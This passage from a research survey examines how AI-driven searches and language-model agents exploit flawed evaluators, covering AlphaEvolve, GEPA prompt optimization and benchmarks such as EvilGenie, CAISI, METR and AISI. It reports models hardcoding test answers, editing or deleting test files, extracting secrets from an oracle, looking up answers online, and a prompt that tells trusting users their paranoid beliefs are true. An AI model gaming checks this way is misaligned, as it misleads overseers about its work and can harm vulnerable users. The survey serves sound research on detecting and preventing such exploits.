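The team never returned to the problem, but they say they would allow only bounded step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. A computer can calculate the integrals of such functions exactly, so the search would have no estimation errors to exploit. The same restriction worked well on the related problems in the paper.

### Conditions checked at separate points

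Many of the mathematical problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but an evaluator that tests points one by one cannot test them all. Suppose it tests every multiple of 0.01. The function (x − 0.501)(x − 0.509) is positive at all of them but negative between 0.501 and 0.509. If small violations improve the score, the search will tend to find functions that violate the requirement only between the tested points.

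On one problem, the score was better the earlier a function changed sign for the last time, so an evaluator that misses the last sign change gives too good a score. The researchers compared a fast verifier they call leaky, which used ordinary rounded arithmetic, with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. On another problem, they sampled each polynomial on one mesh of points during the search and checked the finished constructions on a finer mesh. This takes less computation than using the finer mesh throughout, but the run is wasted if the search has converged on an exploit.

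The same difficulty arises with movement. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, a program proposes a path around two corners, and the evaluator carves away every part of the object that leaves the corridor. If the path had large jumps, part of the object could pass through a wall between checks. The team smoothed the paths into very small steps and calculated that the object's volume was certain to be at least 1.81, with a best estimate of 1.84. Even the lower figure exceeds the volumes of earlier candidates, which were about 1.74 and 1.77.

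Evolution without a language model has also found this kind of gap. In an experiment with simulated soft robots, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, and the robots evolved to have very few. Their lowest parts sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them back out. Each push added energy, which made the robots drift across the floor.

### Polygons, cylinders and networks

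Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample is a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others equally far from it. The first verifier accepted distances that were only nearly equal. A program can satisfy it by crowding vertices together, because two points in almost the same place are almost equally far from any third point.

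Georgiev and colleagues describe a scoring rule that scales each polygon to the same overall size and divides its error by the square of its shortest side, so halving that side makes the error count four times as much. With this rule, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex had three others at equal distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none with four. That may mean no such polygon exists. But the rule also penalizes legitimate polygons with short sides, so it could make a real counterexample harder to find.

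For a problem about infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another, the researchers blocked an exploit by requiring every contact to lie inside a cube with side length 100. Two nearly parallel cylinders can meet extremely far away, and the usual formula for the distance between their axes then divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies rounding errors. For a problem about points and lines, they avoided rounding by allowing only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes, though this also rules out some legitimate arrangements.

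The clearest reported exploit, which involves no rounding, arose in a problem that asks how few triangles a large network can have if a given share of all possible pairs of points are connected. Razborov had already proved the exact answer, and the team wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. A program had to submit 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network on a chart, with the share of connected pairs on the horizontal axis and the share of triples that form triangles on the vertical axis. It then joined the plotted points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which the program had to minimize.

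Two networks show the mistake. In the first, the points form two equal groups and every pair from different groups is connected, so half of all pairs are connected and there are no triangles. With three equal groups, two-thirds of the pairs are connected and 22.2% of the triples are triangles. Halfway along the straight line between them, 58.3% of the pairs are connected and 11.1% of the triples are triangles, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 11.9% there. The line passes through combinations of these percentages that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible, which made its total smaller than the true minimum.

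The corrected evaluator uses only guaranteed limits between the submitted networks. Removing connections can't create triangles, so a network's triangle share is also an upper limit for the minimum at any lower connection share. The minimum rises at most three times as fast as the share of connected pairs, which gives an upper limit at higher connection shares. With only the two networks above, the evaluator now assigns 22.2% at the halfway point instead of 11.1%. This overestimates the minimum, and a program can lower it only by submitting real networks in between. AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve.

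To make the task harder, the researchers had told AlphaEvolve only to find 100 lists of numbers, without saying what the lists stood for. AlphaEvolve followed the prompt exactly, and unless the model inferred what the lists stood for, it had no information that some areas were impossible.

### An oracle that gave away the answer

In a side experiment, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that could call language models. Each program played a game in which it had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A correct answer earned 1,000 units of an invented currency. Finding the function's value at one point cost 1 unit, and asking a simple question of an "oracle", a language model that knew the function, cost 10. The game ended after five wrong answers.

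At first the programs asked the oracle sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Testing one program took hundreds of oracle calls, so the team had to use a very cheap model as the oracle, and it didn't always follow its instruction to keep the function secret. When a question was phrased in a certain way, the model sometimes gave the function away at the start of its reply, for example by saying that it was straightforward to decide whether 1/(x + 6) is periodic. Eventually the best programs just got the oracle to reveal the function as quickly as possible.

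Georgiev and colleagues closed the gap by counting any reply from the oracle other than "yes" or "no" as "yes". Each reply could then carry at most one bit of information, whatever its wording. The fix did not address the oracle's mistakes, which were common for complicated functions. The evolved programs did better than programs without access to language models, but the researchers found them less reliable than they had hoped.

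### Good results on too few cases

A candidate can also get a perfect score because the evaluator tests too few cases. One task, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. For n = 2025, an easy arrangement uses 4,048 tiles and the best one uses 2,112. The prompt told AlphaEvolve to find a construction for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares such as 36 and 2025.

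The evolved programs were optimal for all perfect squares and inconsistent for other sizes. The researchers knew about this gap, so it did not mislead them. They had instructed the proposer to cover every size, but the loop could select only for the sizes it tested, so the results followed the test rather than the instruction.

Another result was more misleading. The team used AlphaEvolve to look for sets of numbers whose sums and products both take few different values, and it seemed to beat an established growth rate for primes of around a billion. After analysing the sets, the researchers concluded that the improvement came from the sets' limited size and would disappear for much larger ones. The sets themselves were genuine, so a stricter check of each one would not have exposed the problem.

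### When no score is impossible

Some exploits are unusually easy to notice in mathematics because a score beyond a proven limit is wrong, while most engineering work has no such limit to check against.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to design probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The search started from an existing design called an attention probe and aimed to reduce a weighted combination of false alarms and missed attacks. A design can lower that number by recognizing attacks better or by fitting peculiarities of the data, and the two scores would look equally believable.

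The researchers' main protection was separate test data. They distinguish nine kinds of prompt, including harmless short requests, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Their validation data, which they used to choose the probes' decision thresholds, contains only two kinds. The test data contains all nine, and four of them, including all those with long prompts, appear only there. No prompt appears in more than one set. The researchers estimated by resampling that one of the AlphaEvolve designs had a more than 95% probability of outperforming the other baselines on the test data.

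The winning design's success on the final tests is better evidence than a high score in the search, partly because the tests used a measure it had not been selected for. The team ran the search early in the project, when it weighted errors somewhat differently. The work still shows how an evaluator can omit something important. The attention probe raises too many false alarms on long prompts. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much and made the AlphaEvolve search much more expensive, so the researchers left them out. As a result, the search did not favor designs that corrected this weakness.

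### What each exploit required

The reported cases differ in what a search needed to find them. The table also includes one program from the earlier audits, the Cloudcast program that searched the call stack for functions with names such as "eval". Some cases fit more than one row.

| What the exploit required | Examples | Could blind search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical slack | Overflowing brake forces, twitching swimmers, irregular functions, crowded polygon vertices | Yes, and it found the first two |
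| A missing or mistaken check | Empty list, deleted answer files, straight lines between networks | Yes, and it found the first two |
| Several coordinated changes | Organisms that recognize a test and stop replicating | Yes, at least when partial versions help |
| Knowledge of language or of how people write evaluators | Questions that make the oracle reveal the function, the call-stack program | Very unlikely |

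Blind search could probably have found most of the AlphaEvolve exploits in mathematics. Moving two polygon vertices slightly closer together makes their distances more equal, and moving a point on the network chart can slightly reduce the area. An ordinary numerical optimizer with the same evaluator would tend to make the same moves. The language model may have sped up the search, since it can write a good optimizer in one reply, but the exploits did not depend on its understanding.

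Ofria's organisms are harder to classify. Their trick combined recognizing the test with holding back during it. Recognition is useless by itself, and holding back all the time is a disadvantage, so a blind search seems very unlikely to find the combination in one edit. But selection could have built it step by step if partial versions helped. They may have, because a mutant could pass the test without stopping completely, as long as it was no faster there than its parent.

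The oracle exploit needed a language model, because random edits to an English question nearly always turn it into nonsense. But the model may not have planned the exploit. The legitimate questions already included some about periodicity, and a careless answer to one of these was worth 1,000 units and took 10 to get. The model could have kept writing reasonable questions with slightly different wording, while selection found the exploit by keeping the versions that leaked most often.

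The call-stack program remains the best candidate for an example of planning, because none of its steps obviously raises the score without the others. Blind evolution produced nothing comparable in the cases above, and a search over brake pressures or body shapes could not represent such a program.

### Rates, intent and unnoticed exploits

These reports can't show how often exploits occur. Lehman, Clune and colleagues call their selection a "greatest hits" collection, and nobody counted the experiments that ran without incident. Georgiev and colleagues are more systematic, since they report failures as well as successes and include problems they tried only briefly. But they count problems rather than runs or candidates, and they built guards against exploits into several evaluators. They come closest to giving a rate when they remark that the system always cheated eventually on the integral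 problem, but that remark covers one badly protected evaluator and an unstated number of runs. The re-execution audits do give counts, but for far fewer tasks.

The reports are also weak evidence of intent. Researchers use much the same language whether or not the search involved a language model. AlphaEvolve "figured out" how to cheat, and evolved creatures "learned" to exploit a physics bug, though readers know the second is a figure of speech. Researchers would probably describe a language model's behaviour in the same words whether it had planned an exploit or found one by chance, so their wording can't establish intent. Tests of the model on its own are better evidence.

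An unexpected result can also come from a mistake in the researchers' analysis rather than an exploit. On a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve kept falling short of a score that the researchers believed was possible. They eventually realized that they had overlooked a condition, and that AlphaEvolve's results were correct.

The largest gap in the evidence is exploits that looked like ordinary successes. Feldt became suspicious because his controllers were nearly perfect immediately, and the triangle exploit was noticed because the area was smaller than a theorem allows. Suppose searches produce ten exploits with impossible scores and ten that score 2% above the best legitimate solution. If users notice 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, they will report on average nine of the first and one of the second, although the two kinds are equally common.

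This bias also affects the comparison with blind search. Users are likely to notice exploits of numerical slack and missing checks because they often produce implausible scores, and blind search can find these exploits too. A model that predicts its evaluator's behavior accurately could instead write an exploit that produces a modest, believable improvement. These reports may therefore contain few planned exploits either because such exploits are rare or because they are harder to notice.

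## Experiments with automated prompt optimizers

An exploit with a modest, believable score can go unnoticed in a long program. Prompt optimizers might make such exploits easier to detect, because their output is usually about a page of English. The model's weights stay fixed during the search, so the search can change the system only through that page.

A prompt optimizer uses a language model in two roles. The proposer writes a prompt, and an *executor*, which may be a different model, reads it and does the task. The evaluator then scores the executor's answers. A program's code largely determines what it does, but an executor may follow, misread or ignore an instruction, and another executor may respond differently to the same prompt.

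Scores are also noisy, because an executor can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose a prompt and its rewrite are equally good, and the executor answers each question correctly 60% of the time with either one. On a batch of five questions, the rewrite will outscore the original 37% of the time by chance.

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE, 2022), the earliest of these optimizers, had a language model guess the instruction behind a set of example questions and answers, then scored many guesses and kept the best. It barely iterated, so it was close to independent sampling. OPRO (2023) showed the model its earlier instructions with their scores and asked for a better one. Promptbreeder (2023) ran a full evolutionary loop that evolved both the prompts and the requests that told the model how to rewrite them. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) uses a simplified version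 of Promptbreeder, in which each mutation uses one of three requests, picked at random, for a prompt that is clearer, more explicit about reasoning, or more concise. The model proposing the new prompt is given the task description and the parent prompt, but no examples of what went wrong.

### GEPA step by step

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) shows the proposer what went wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a system that starts with a simple prompt, a set of example tasks and an evaluator. The evaluator returns written comments with each score, such as a compiler's error message or the requirements that an answer failed. GEPA sets some of the examples aside for selection and learns from the rest. It then repeats four steps:

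1. It picks a prompt from the archive, runs the executor on a small batch of the learning examples and records the full transcripts.
2. The proposer reads the prompt, transcripts, scores and comments, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a new prompt.
3. The executor tries the new prompt on the same batch, and GEPA discards the prompt unless the average score improves.
4. A prompt that passes is scored on every selection example and enters the archive with a record of its parent.

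When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the selection examples. The proposer reads the evaluator's comments, so corrupted feedback can also steer these optimizers. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) examines this risk.

In one published example, a run expanded a one-line prompt into one that fills most of a page. The task was to write a second search query after a first search had found only part of an answer. The starting prompt just named the inputs and the output. The final prompt explains that the first search often covers only one of the things being asked about, and that the second query should target what is missing. It also includes a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago, presumably left over from a training question.

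GEPA's rule for choosing parents keeps any prompt that is best on at least one selection example, unless another prompt does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. In this made-up archive, all three prompts survive:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.38 |

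GEPA chooses a parent prompt with probability proportional to the number of examples on which it has the top score, so it chooses A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. A loop that always took the best average would choose B every time. Like a MAP-Elites grid, GEPA's rule preserves unusual exploits as well as unusual ideas, so C would survive even if its 0.9 came from a grading error.

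Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's selection rule with two alternatives on four tasks, keeping the rest of the system the same. GEPA's rule raised the score by 12.44 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.05 for always building on the prompt with the best average score and 5.11 for keeping the top four prompts. This is more direct evidence about selection than the inheritance experiments of Yang and Shi.

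### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method. They applied both methods to Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO had 24,000 *rollouts* (scored attempts at an example) per task. The table gives scores on separate test questions.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
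|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (contest mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
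| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, but most of its lead comes from the two that involve searching for documents. Its lead on LiveBench-Math is less than a point. GRPO scored 6 points higher on AIME-2025, or about two of the contest's 30 problems.

GEPA used most of its rollouts to select prompts. Its proposer learned from only 79 to 737 rollouts per task, so reading transcripts is evidently a very efficient way to find out what an evaluator rewards. The efficiency may not come from searching over prompts, because GEPA's proposer read the evaluator's comments as well as the scores, while GRPO received only a score for each attempt.

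Other comparisons favour reinforcement learning more. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites one study in which GRPO did better than a simple prompt search on some tasks, and another in which reinforcement learning was better at discovering loopholes than methods that don't update the model's weights. If reinforcement learning finds exploits that prompt search misses, an optimized prompt with no exploits in it is weak evidence that a reward is safe to train on.

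### Three rewards built to be exploited

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, deliberately gave GEPA flawed rewards to see whether its prompts would describe the flaws. They compared the results with models they had trained by reinforcement learning on the same rewards. There were three settings:

- In Hinted MMLU, the executor answers multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint toward a wrong answer. The reward is for following the hint if there is one, and for answering correctly if there isn't.
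- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users describe mistaken or speculative beliefs. Notes from past conversations show whether each user follows an AI's advice without checking it. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users.
- In Word Chain, the executor links words through common phrases (ROCK, ROLL, DICE) and then criticizes its own chain. A language model grades the result after reading the criticism, so an executor that admits a weak link risks losing credit for it.

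Biddulph and Carroll checked whether GEPA's prompts mentioned the exploit. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, they checked the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A large majority of the prompts that made the executor exploit the reward often described how to do it. In all three settings, the chains of thought of models that exploited the reward at similar rates described the exploit less consistently.

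Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose settings that favour the prompts, with exploits that a model can carry out without writing out its reasoning, such as agreeing with a user. Coding exploits usually require some reasoning, so they show up in the chain of thought more often, and the prompts would probably have a smaller advantage on them.

### From reward to instruction to removal

Suppose a user of the Targeted Sycophancy system says that the tiles at home are tracking them, and the notes show that this user tends to act on advice without review. An ordinary model would answer that there is no evidence of tracking and would get a low reward. The same answer would get a high reward for another user who has the same worry but usually consults professionals. The proposer receives both transcripts and their rewards, and has to infer what differs between the two cases.

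In the prompt that Biddulph and Carroll publish, the executor must scan the notes and sort users into skeptics and believers. For skeptics, it must debunk the suspicion and cite psychology, stress or fatigue. For believers, it must treat the suspicion as "objectively true and supported by hidden knowledge or advanced tech". The prompt then lists keywords such as "Quantum" and "Security reports". It presents the procedure as a way to match an expert's style and maximize reward, and never calls it cheating. A reader can recognize the exploit only by knowing that frightened people shouldn't be told that their tiles are spying on them.

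Much of the prompt is about other things, such as putting the first words of paragraphs in bold and avoiding section headings. Biddulph and Carroll developed an automatic method that deletes whatever doesn't contribute to the reward. Here it removed the formatting rules and kept the sorting of users. The formatting rules had probably spread by hitchhiking, as unscored features can in program search.

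Shortening prompts matters because people rarely read long ones carefully. *PrefPO* (2026) reports that an older optimizer, TextGrad, expanded prompts to 14.7 times their original length on average, compared with 2.2 times for the most economical version of PrefPO's own optimizer. A language-model judge also flagged "prompt hacking", in which the optimizer games its criteria, in 86% of TextGrad's results and 31% of the economical version's. The judge usually gave the same verdict all three times, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was accurate.

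The last step is to remove the exploit from the prompt, which Biddulph and Carroll call sanitizing. In their example, the sanitized prompt no longer sorts users or mentions believers. The executor now tells every user that there is no scientific evidence, explains the worry through psychology or stress, and suggests professional help such as therapy. That suggestion is worth keeping, and the search found it because the reward for skeptical users included a point for recommending that they talk to a human.

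In a hypothetical case where half the users are trusting and every reply that fits the reward earns 1 point, sanitizing the prompt lowers the average reward from 1 point to 0.5 and raises the share of users who get honest answers from half to all. In the experiments, too, using a language model to remove the exploit text generally lowered the reward that GEPA had optimized, raised the intended measure of quality, and made exploits less frequent.

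Deleting a passage from the prompt also tests its effect, because if the behaviour stops, the passage was helping to cause it. A chain of thought is harder to test this way, since a model may behave the same whether or not it writes down its reasons.

### Help from a teacher

In two of the three settings, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. GEPA makes fewer and larger changes than training does, and some strategies may be hard to put into words. Biddulph and Carroll therefore trained a teacher model by reinforcement learning and gave GEPA examples of the teacher's outputs on the same task. This improved the prompts, even when the examples left out the teacher's reasoning.

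The abstract by Biddulph and Carroll describes the method as combining the performance of reinforcement learning with the readability of prompts. Their post claims only that the teacher partially closes the gap. The difference matters to anyone using the method to find out what a trained model has learned. If a teacher gets a reward of 0.9 and the prompt that imitates it gets 0.7, some of what the teacher does isn't in the prompt, and the missing part could be an exploit. Even equal rewards wouldn't prove that both use the same strategy.

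### Does a learned exploit have to be in the prompt?

The case for reading prompts rests on a claim that Biddulph and Carroll call intuitive, that any strategy GEPA learns must be stated in the prompt. Because the executor's weights don't change, the prompt is almost certainly the cause of any change in the executor's behaviour beyond chance, but a prompt can cause a behaviour without describing it.

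The clearest evidence comes from *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026), which deliberately searched for such texts. A language model wrote prompts with no apparent connection to the task, and a filter rejected any that used forbidden words, such as "equation" or "calculate" for mathematics. The search started with 24 prompts. In each of three rounds, it kept the best five and had the model vary them.

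One goal was to make an executor always choose option A on multiple-choice tests. A sentence-by-sentence search of the unrelated prompts would not have found an instruction to pick A. With the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, these prompts led to A 99% to 100% of the time on three tests, compared with 89% to 92% for the plain command "Always pick the first answer."

However, Batorski and colleagues had asked for prompts on themes of being first, so a suspicious reader might have noticed the pattern. They also tried strings of meaningless characters, with just enough English to specify the answer format. On one test, these strings got the same model to choose A only 57% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the readable prompts. Steering a model to one particular answer therefore seems to need some meaning in the text, which a reader can at least look for.

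Other results in the paper are less impressive than they look. Unrelated prompts raised the larger Qwen's average accuracy over seven benchmarks to 73%, against 68% for an optimizer that knew the task. But the same model scored only 47% to 83% on grade-school word problems with the standard prompts, which looks too low for its size. It may have been losing marks for the format of its answers, in which case almost any prompt that made it answer directly would have helped. Gibberish did as well as readable prompts here. When the goal was to make models answer with prime numbers, all four did so 14% to 15% of the time, which may just be how often the correct answers are prime.

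Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's reward, so that it searched for prompts that lowered accuracy on contest mathematics without contradicting the task. The winning prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction. It reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%, an effect few people would have predicted from reading the prompt, although every word of it is readable. The model ended most of its answers with the placeholder from the formatting rule instead of a number.

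*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that edits adding phrases such as "make sure to" or "do not" were associated with lower scores on mathematics. Most people would have thought such phrases harmless. The analysis is observational and preliminary.

In both search experiments, the researchers asked for hidden or harmful effects. GEPA isn't normally used to seek such effects, and Biddulph and Carroll never saw it write a completely uninterpretable prompt. They expect this to hold unless someone trains the proposer to write illegibly. That may be too optimistic, since Batorski and colleagues got gibberish with only an instruction and a filter.

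A partial test would be to run the prompt on a different executor. A prompt that states its strategy should still work, while one that depends on a quirk of one model often won't. Prompts that GEPA optimized for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points. Batorski and colleagues found that their prompts generally transferred poorly, although a prompt for word problems lowered the score of one of the two other models they tried by only about 2 points.

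### Remnants, house style and old habits

Ordinary runs of GEPA also produced exploits that the prompt's text didn't fully explain. In a few cases, the language model that sanitized the prompts removed the main description of an exploit but left phrases that still encouraged it. One Hinted MMLU prompt called the executor "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". Some hints in that setting look like a script that grades the answer, and the phrase made the executor copy the answer from the script more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, the advice to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to bring back agreement with the user's beliefs. Sanitizing still made exploits less frequent, and Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human would notice such phrases.

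A person reading a prompt could easily miss an exploit that looks like a style guide. Wahi describes a production system in which a new prompt adopted the vocabulary that a language-model judge preferred. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. The exploit was visible in the prompt, but an instruction to use certain terms looks like something a manager might have asked for, so only the unchanged precision revealed it.

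The executor can also use an exploit without learning it from the optimized prompt. In an early version of Word Chain, it often skipped the self-criticism before any optimization, so the optimized prompt did not have to mention it. Biddulph and Carroll fixed this by demanding as many objections to each phrase as possible, so that the search had to learn the exploit. Making a similar fix in a real system would require knowing about the habit first. To find it, an auditor should measure how the executor behaves under the starting prompt, because an optimized prompt can explain only what has changed since.

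Executors that can use tools have more ways to exploit an evaluation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports agents that scored 100% by reading cached answer keys, when their true capability was about 68%. Reading the prompt would not have revealed the exploit unless it contained an instruction that sent the agents to those files.

### What readers of the post proposed

In the comments under the post, one reader suggested running GEPA several times with different random seeds to see whether the prompts match. If the prompts from five runs all described the same exploit, it would more likely be a feature of the reward than one proposer's guess. The reader also asked how to identify what a trained model had learned that the prompt didn't capture, and proposed comparing the trained model's internal activations with the prompted model's. Biddulph replied that he would like to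 pursue these ideas but wasn't sure how comparing activations would work.

The same reader thought that the method avoids the well-known danger that a model trained to pass an inspection of its reasoning may learn to hide that reasoning. GEPA rewards prompts that the executor can use, which should push the proposer toward clear wording. That argument holds as long as the inspection doesn't influence the search. Biddulph and Carroll meet this condition because they sanitize a prompt only after the search has finished. A loop that rejected every prompt in which a monitor spotted an exploit and then kept searching would work much like the word filter of Batorski and colleagues. The prompts most likely to survive would be those that cause the exploit without naming it.

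## Tests of the model on its own, without the selection loop

In the Word Chain setting, the executor often skipped its self-criticism before GEPA had changed its prompt, so the habit came from the model rather than from the search. Researchers test models without a selection loop to find similar habits. If a model exploits an evaluator when no outer loop rewards it, the exploit can come from the model's own reasoning or training, and a search that uses the model as its proposer may find the exploit early.

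These tests remove the archive, the parents and the competition between candidates, but they don't remove selection completely. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, so a habit of gaming tests may come from selection during training. Most of the tests also let the model run its program, look at the result and try again.

### Coding problems with the answers within reach

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Each agent had ten minutes in a directory with four files: the problem, a template for the solution, test cases with their answers, and the script that runs the tests. The agent could edit all of them. It could copy the expected answers into its program, write a program that reads them from the test file, or change the script so that every test passes.

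The researchers measured exploits in three ways. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and ran them after the agent had finished, because a program that only knows the visible answers should fail on new cases. Software flagged any change to the test files. Language models read the final code and judged whether it was a real solution. When any of these checks flagged a possible exploit, a person made the final decision.

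The table shows the results for the 145 problems with sound tests.

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine solution that works | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Genuine attempt that fails | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Answers hardcoded | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Test files changed | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
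| Test files deleted | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

The clear exploits were one program from Codex, three from Claude Code and one from Gemini CLI, though Gemini's final program was correct. Gemini also deleted the test files, but this was harmless because its program had already passed. It probably did so because it had learned in training to tidy up.

A heuristic solution handles some inputs properly and guesses the rest, for example by working out small cases and returning 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues count these solutions separately because they may be the best an agent could do. Only 6 of Claude Code's 30 heuristic programs passed all the visible tests, and at least two of its three hardcoded programs failed some. A loop that accepted only perfect scores would have discarded most of these programs, while one that gave credit for each test passed might have kept them as parents.

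The other nine problems had faulty tests that reject correct answers. One problem calls for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for the input 1 its test accepts only the pair 20250126 and 1. Codex hardcoded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but Codex went from one exploit in 145 problems to four in nine, so whether an honest solution can pass makes a large difference.

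Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models in a common framework, including the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no significant overall trend over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, exploits became rarer as ability rose. The researchers caution that the exploits may have moved to problems harder than those in their benchmark.

### The effect of training and difficulty

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as searching server logs or training a small classifier. Every task had an honest solution. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

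DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but V3 learned mainly by imitating examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was only 0.6%. This suggests that training can produce the tendency to exploit before any search begins, although the two models' later training differed in more than one respect. The exact figures also need some caution, because V3's rates for the four task types range from 0.4% to 0.8%, and Thaman describes only ten instances of each task type per model, with six steps each. One exploit in those 60 steps would be 1.7%.

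Thaman then made the tasks harder to solve honestly, with larger files and tighter limits, without changing the opportunities for exploits. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. People tend to use evolutionary search on problems where honest progress is difficult, so rates from easy benchmarks may underestimate how often a proposer uses exploits in that setting.

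### Cheating found by professional evaluators

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, used language models to search its old evaluation records for cheating and published the results in December 2025. On 40 security puzzles in which a model must find a secret string, GPT-5 found the string or a walkthrough online three times, and OpenAI's o3 did so once. On 498 tasks that involved repairing real software, o3 twice looked up the later, corrected version. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of the tasks by fitting its code to the tests, and in one of these it switched off the failing check.

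A third benchmark asks models to attack a server through a particular known weakness. GPT-4o instead kept sending the server random data until the server stopped responding. Several models bypassed the intended weakness, often on the same tasks, which suggests gaps in those tasks more than quirks of one model.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. CAISI checked some models for attempts to guess a secret string without solving the puzzle, and all of them tried at least once, but none succeeded. Some edited test files, but the scoring system restores those files before grading, so the edits had no effect. Such failures are harmless in a single evaluation, but in a search that makes thousands of attempts, a single success is enough, because the search then copies it.

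METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI models can do, had a case in which the treatment of cheating decided the result. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. In June 2026, METR reported these estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

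| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had found for any public model in its standard setup. OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

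On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. A proposer in an evolutionary search could do the same if the loop returned a candidate's printed output, so *AgenticEvolve* withholds that output.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that every model it checked tried to cheat in tests of hacking skill. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI found no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and attributes much of the difference between models to training.

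### Why the rates cannot be pooled

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would not give a meaningful rate at which language models exploit evaluators. Even a single set of runs can give very different rates, depending on what counts as an exploit. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 judged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's programs to be strict exploits, but the rate rises to 25.3% if heuristic solutions are included.

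Some studies count attempted exploits, while others count only successful ones. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a 14.1% rate of attempted cheating for GPT-5.4. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) confirmed six exploits among 453 programs for graphics chips, or 1.3%. But each of those programs was the best of five attempts and had already passed a hidden test and beaten a stricter speed standard, which removed most of the obvious exploits before the count.

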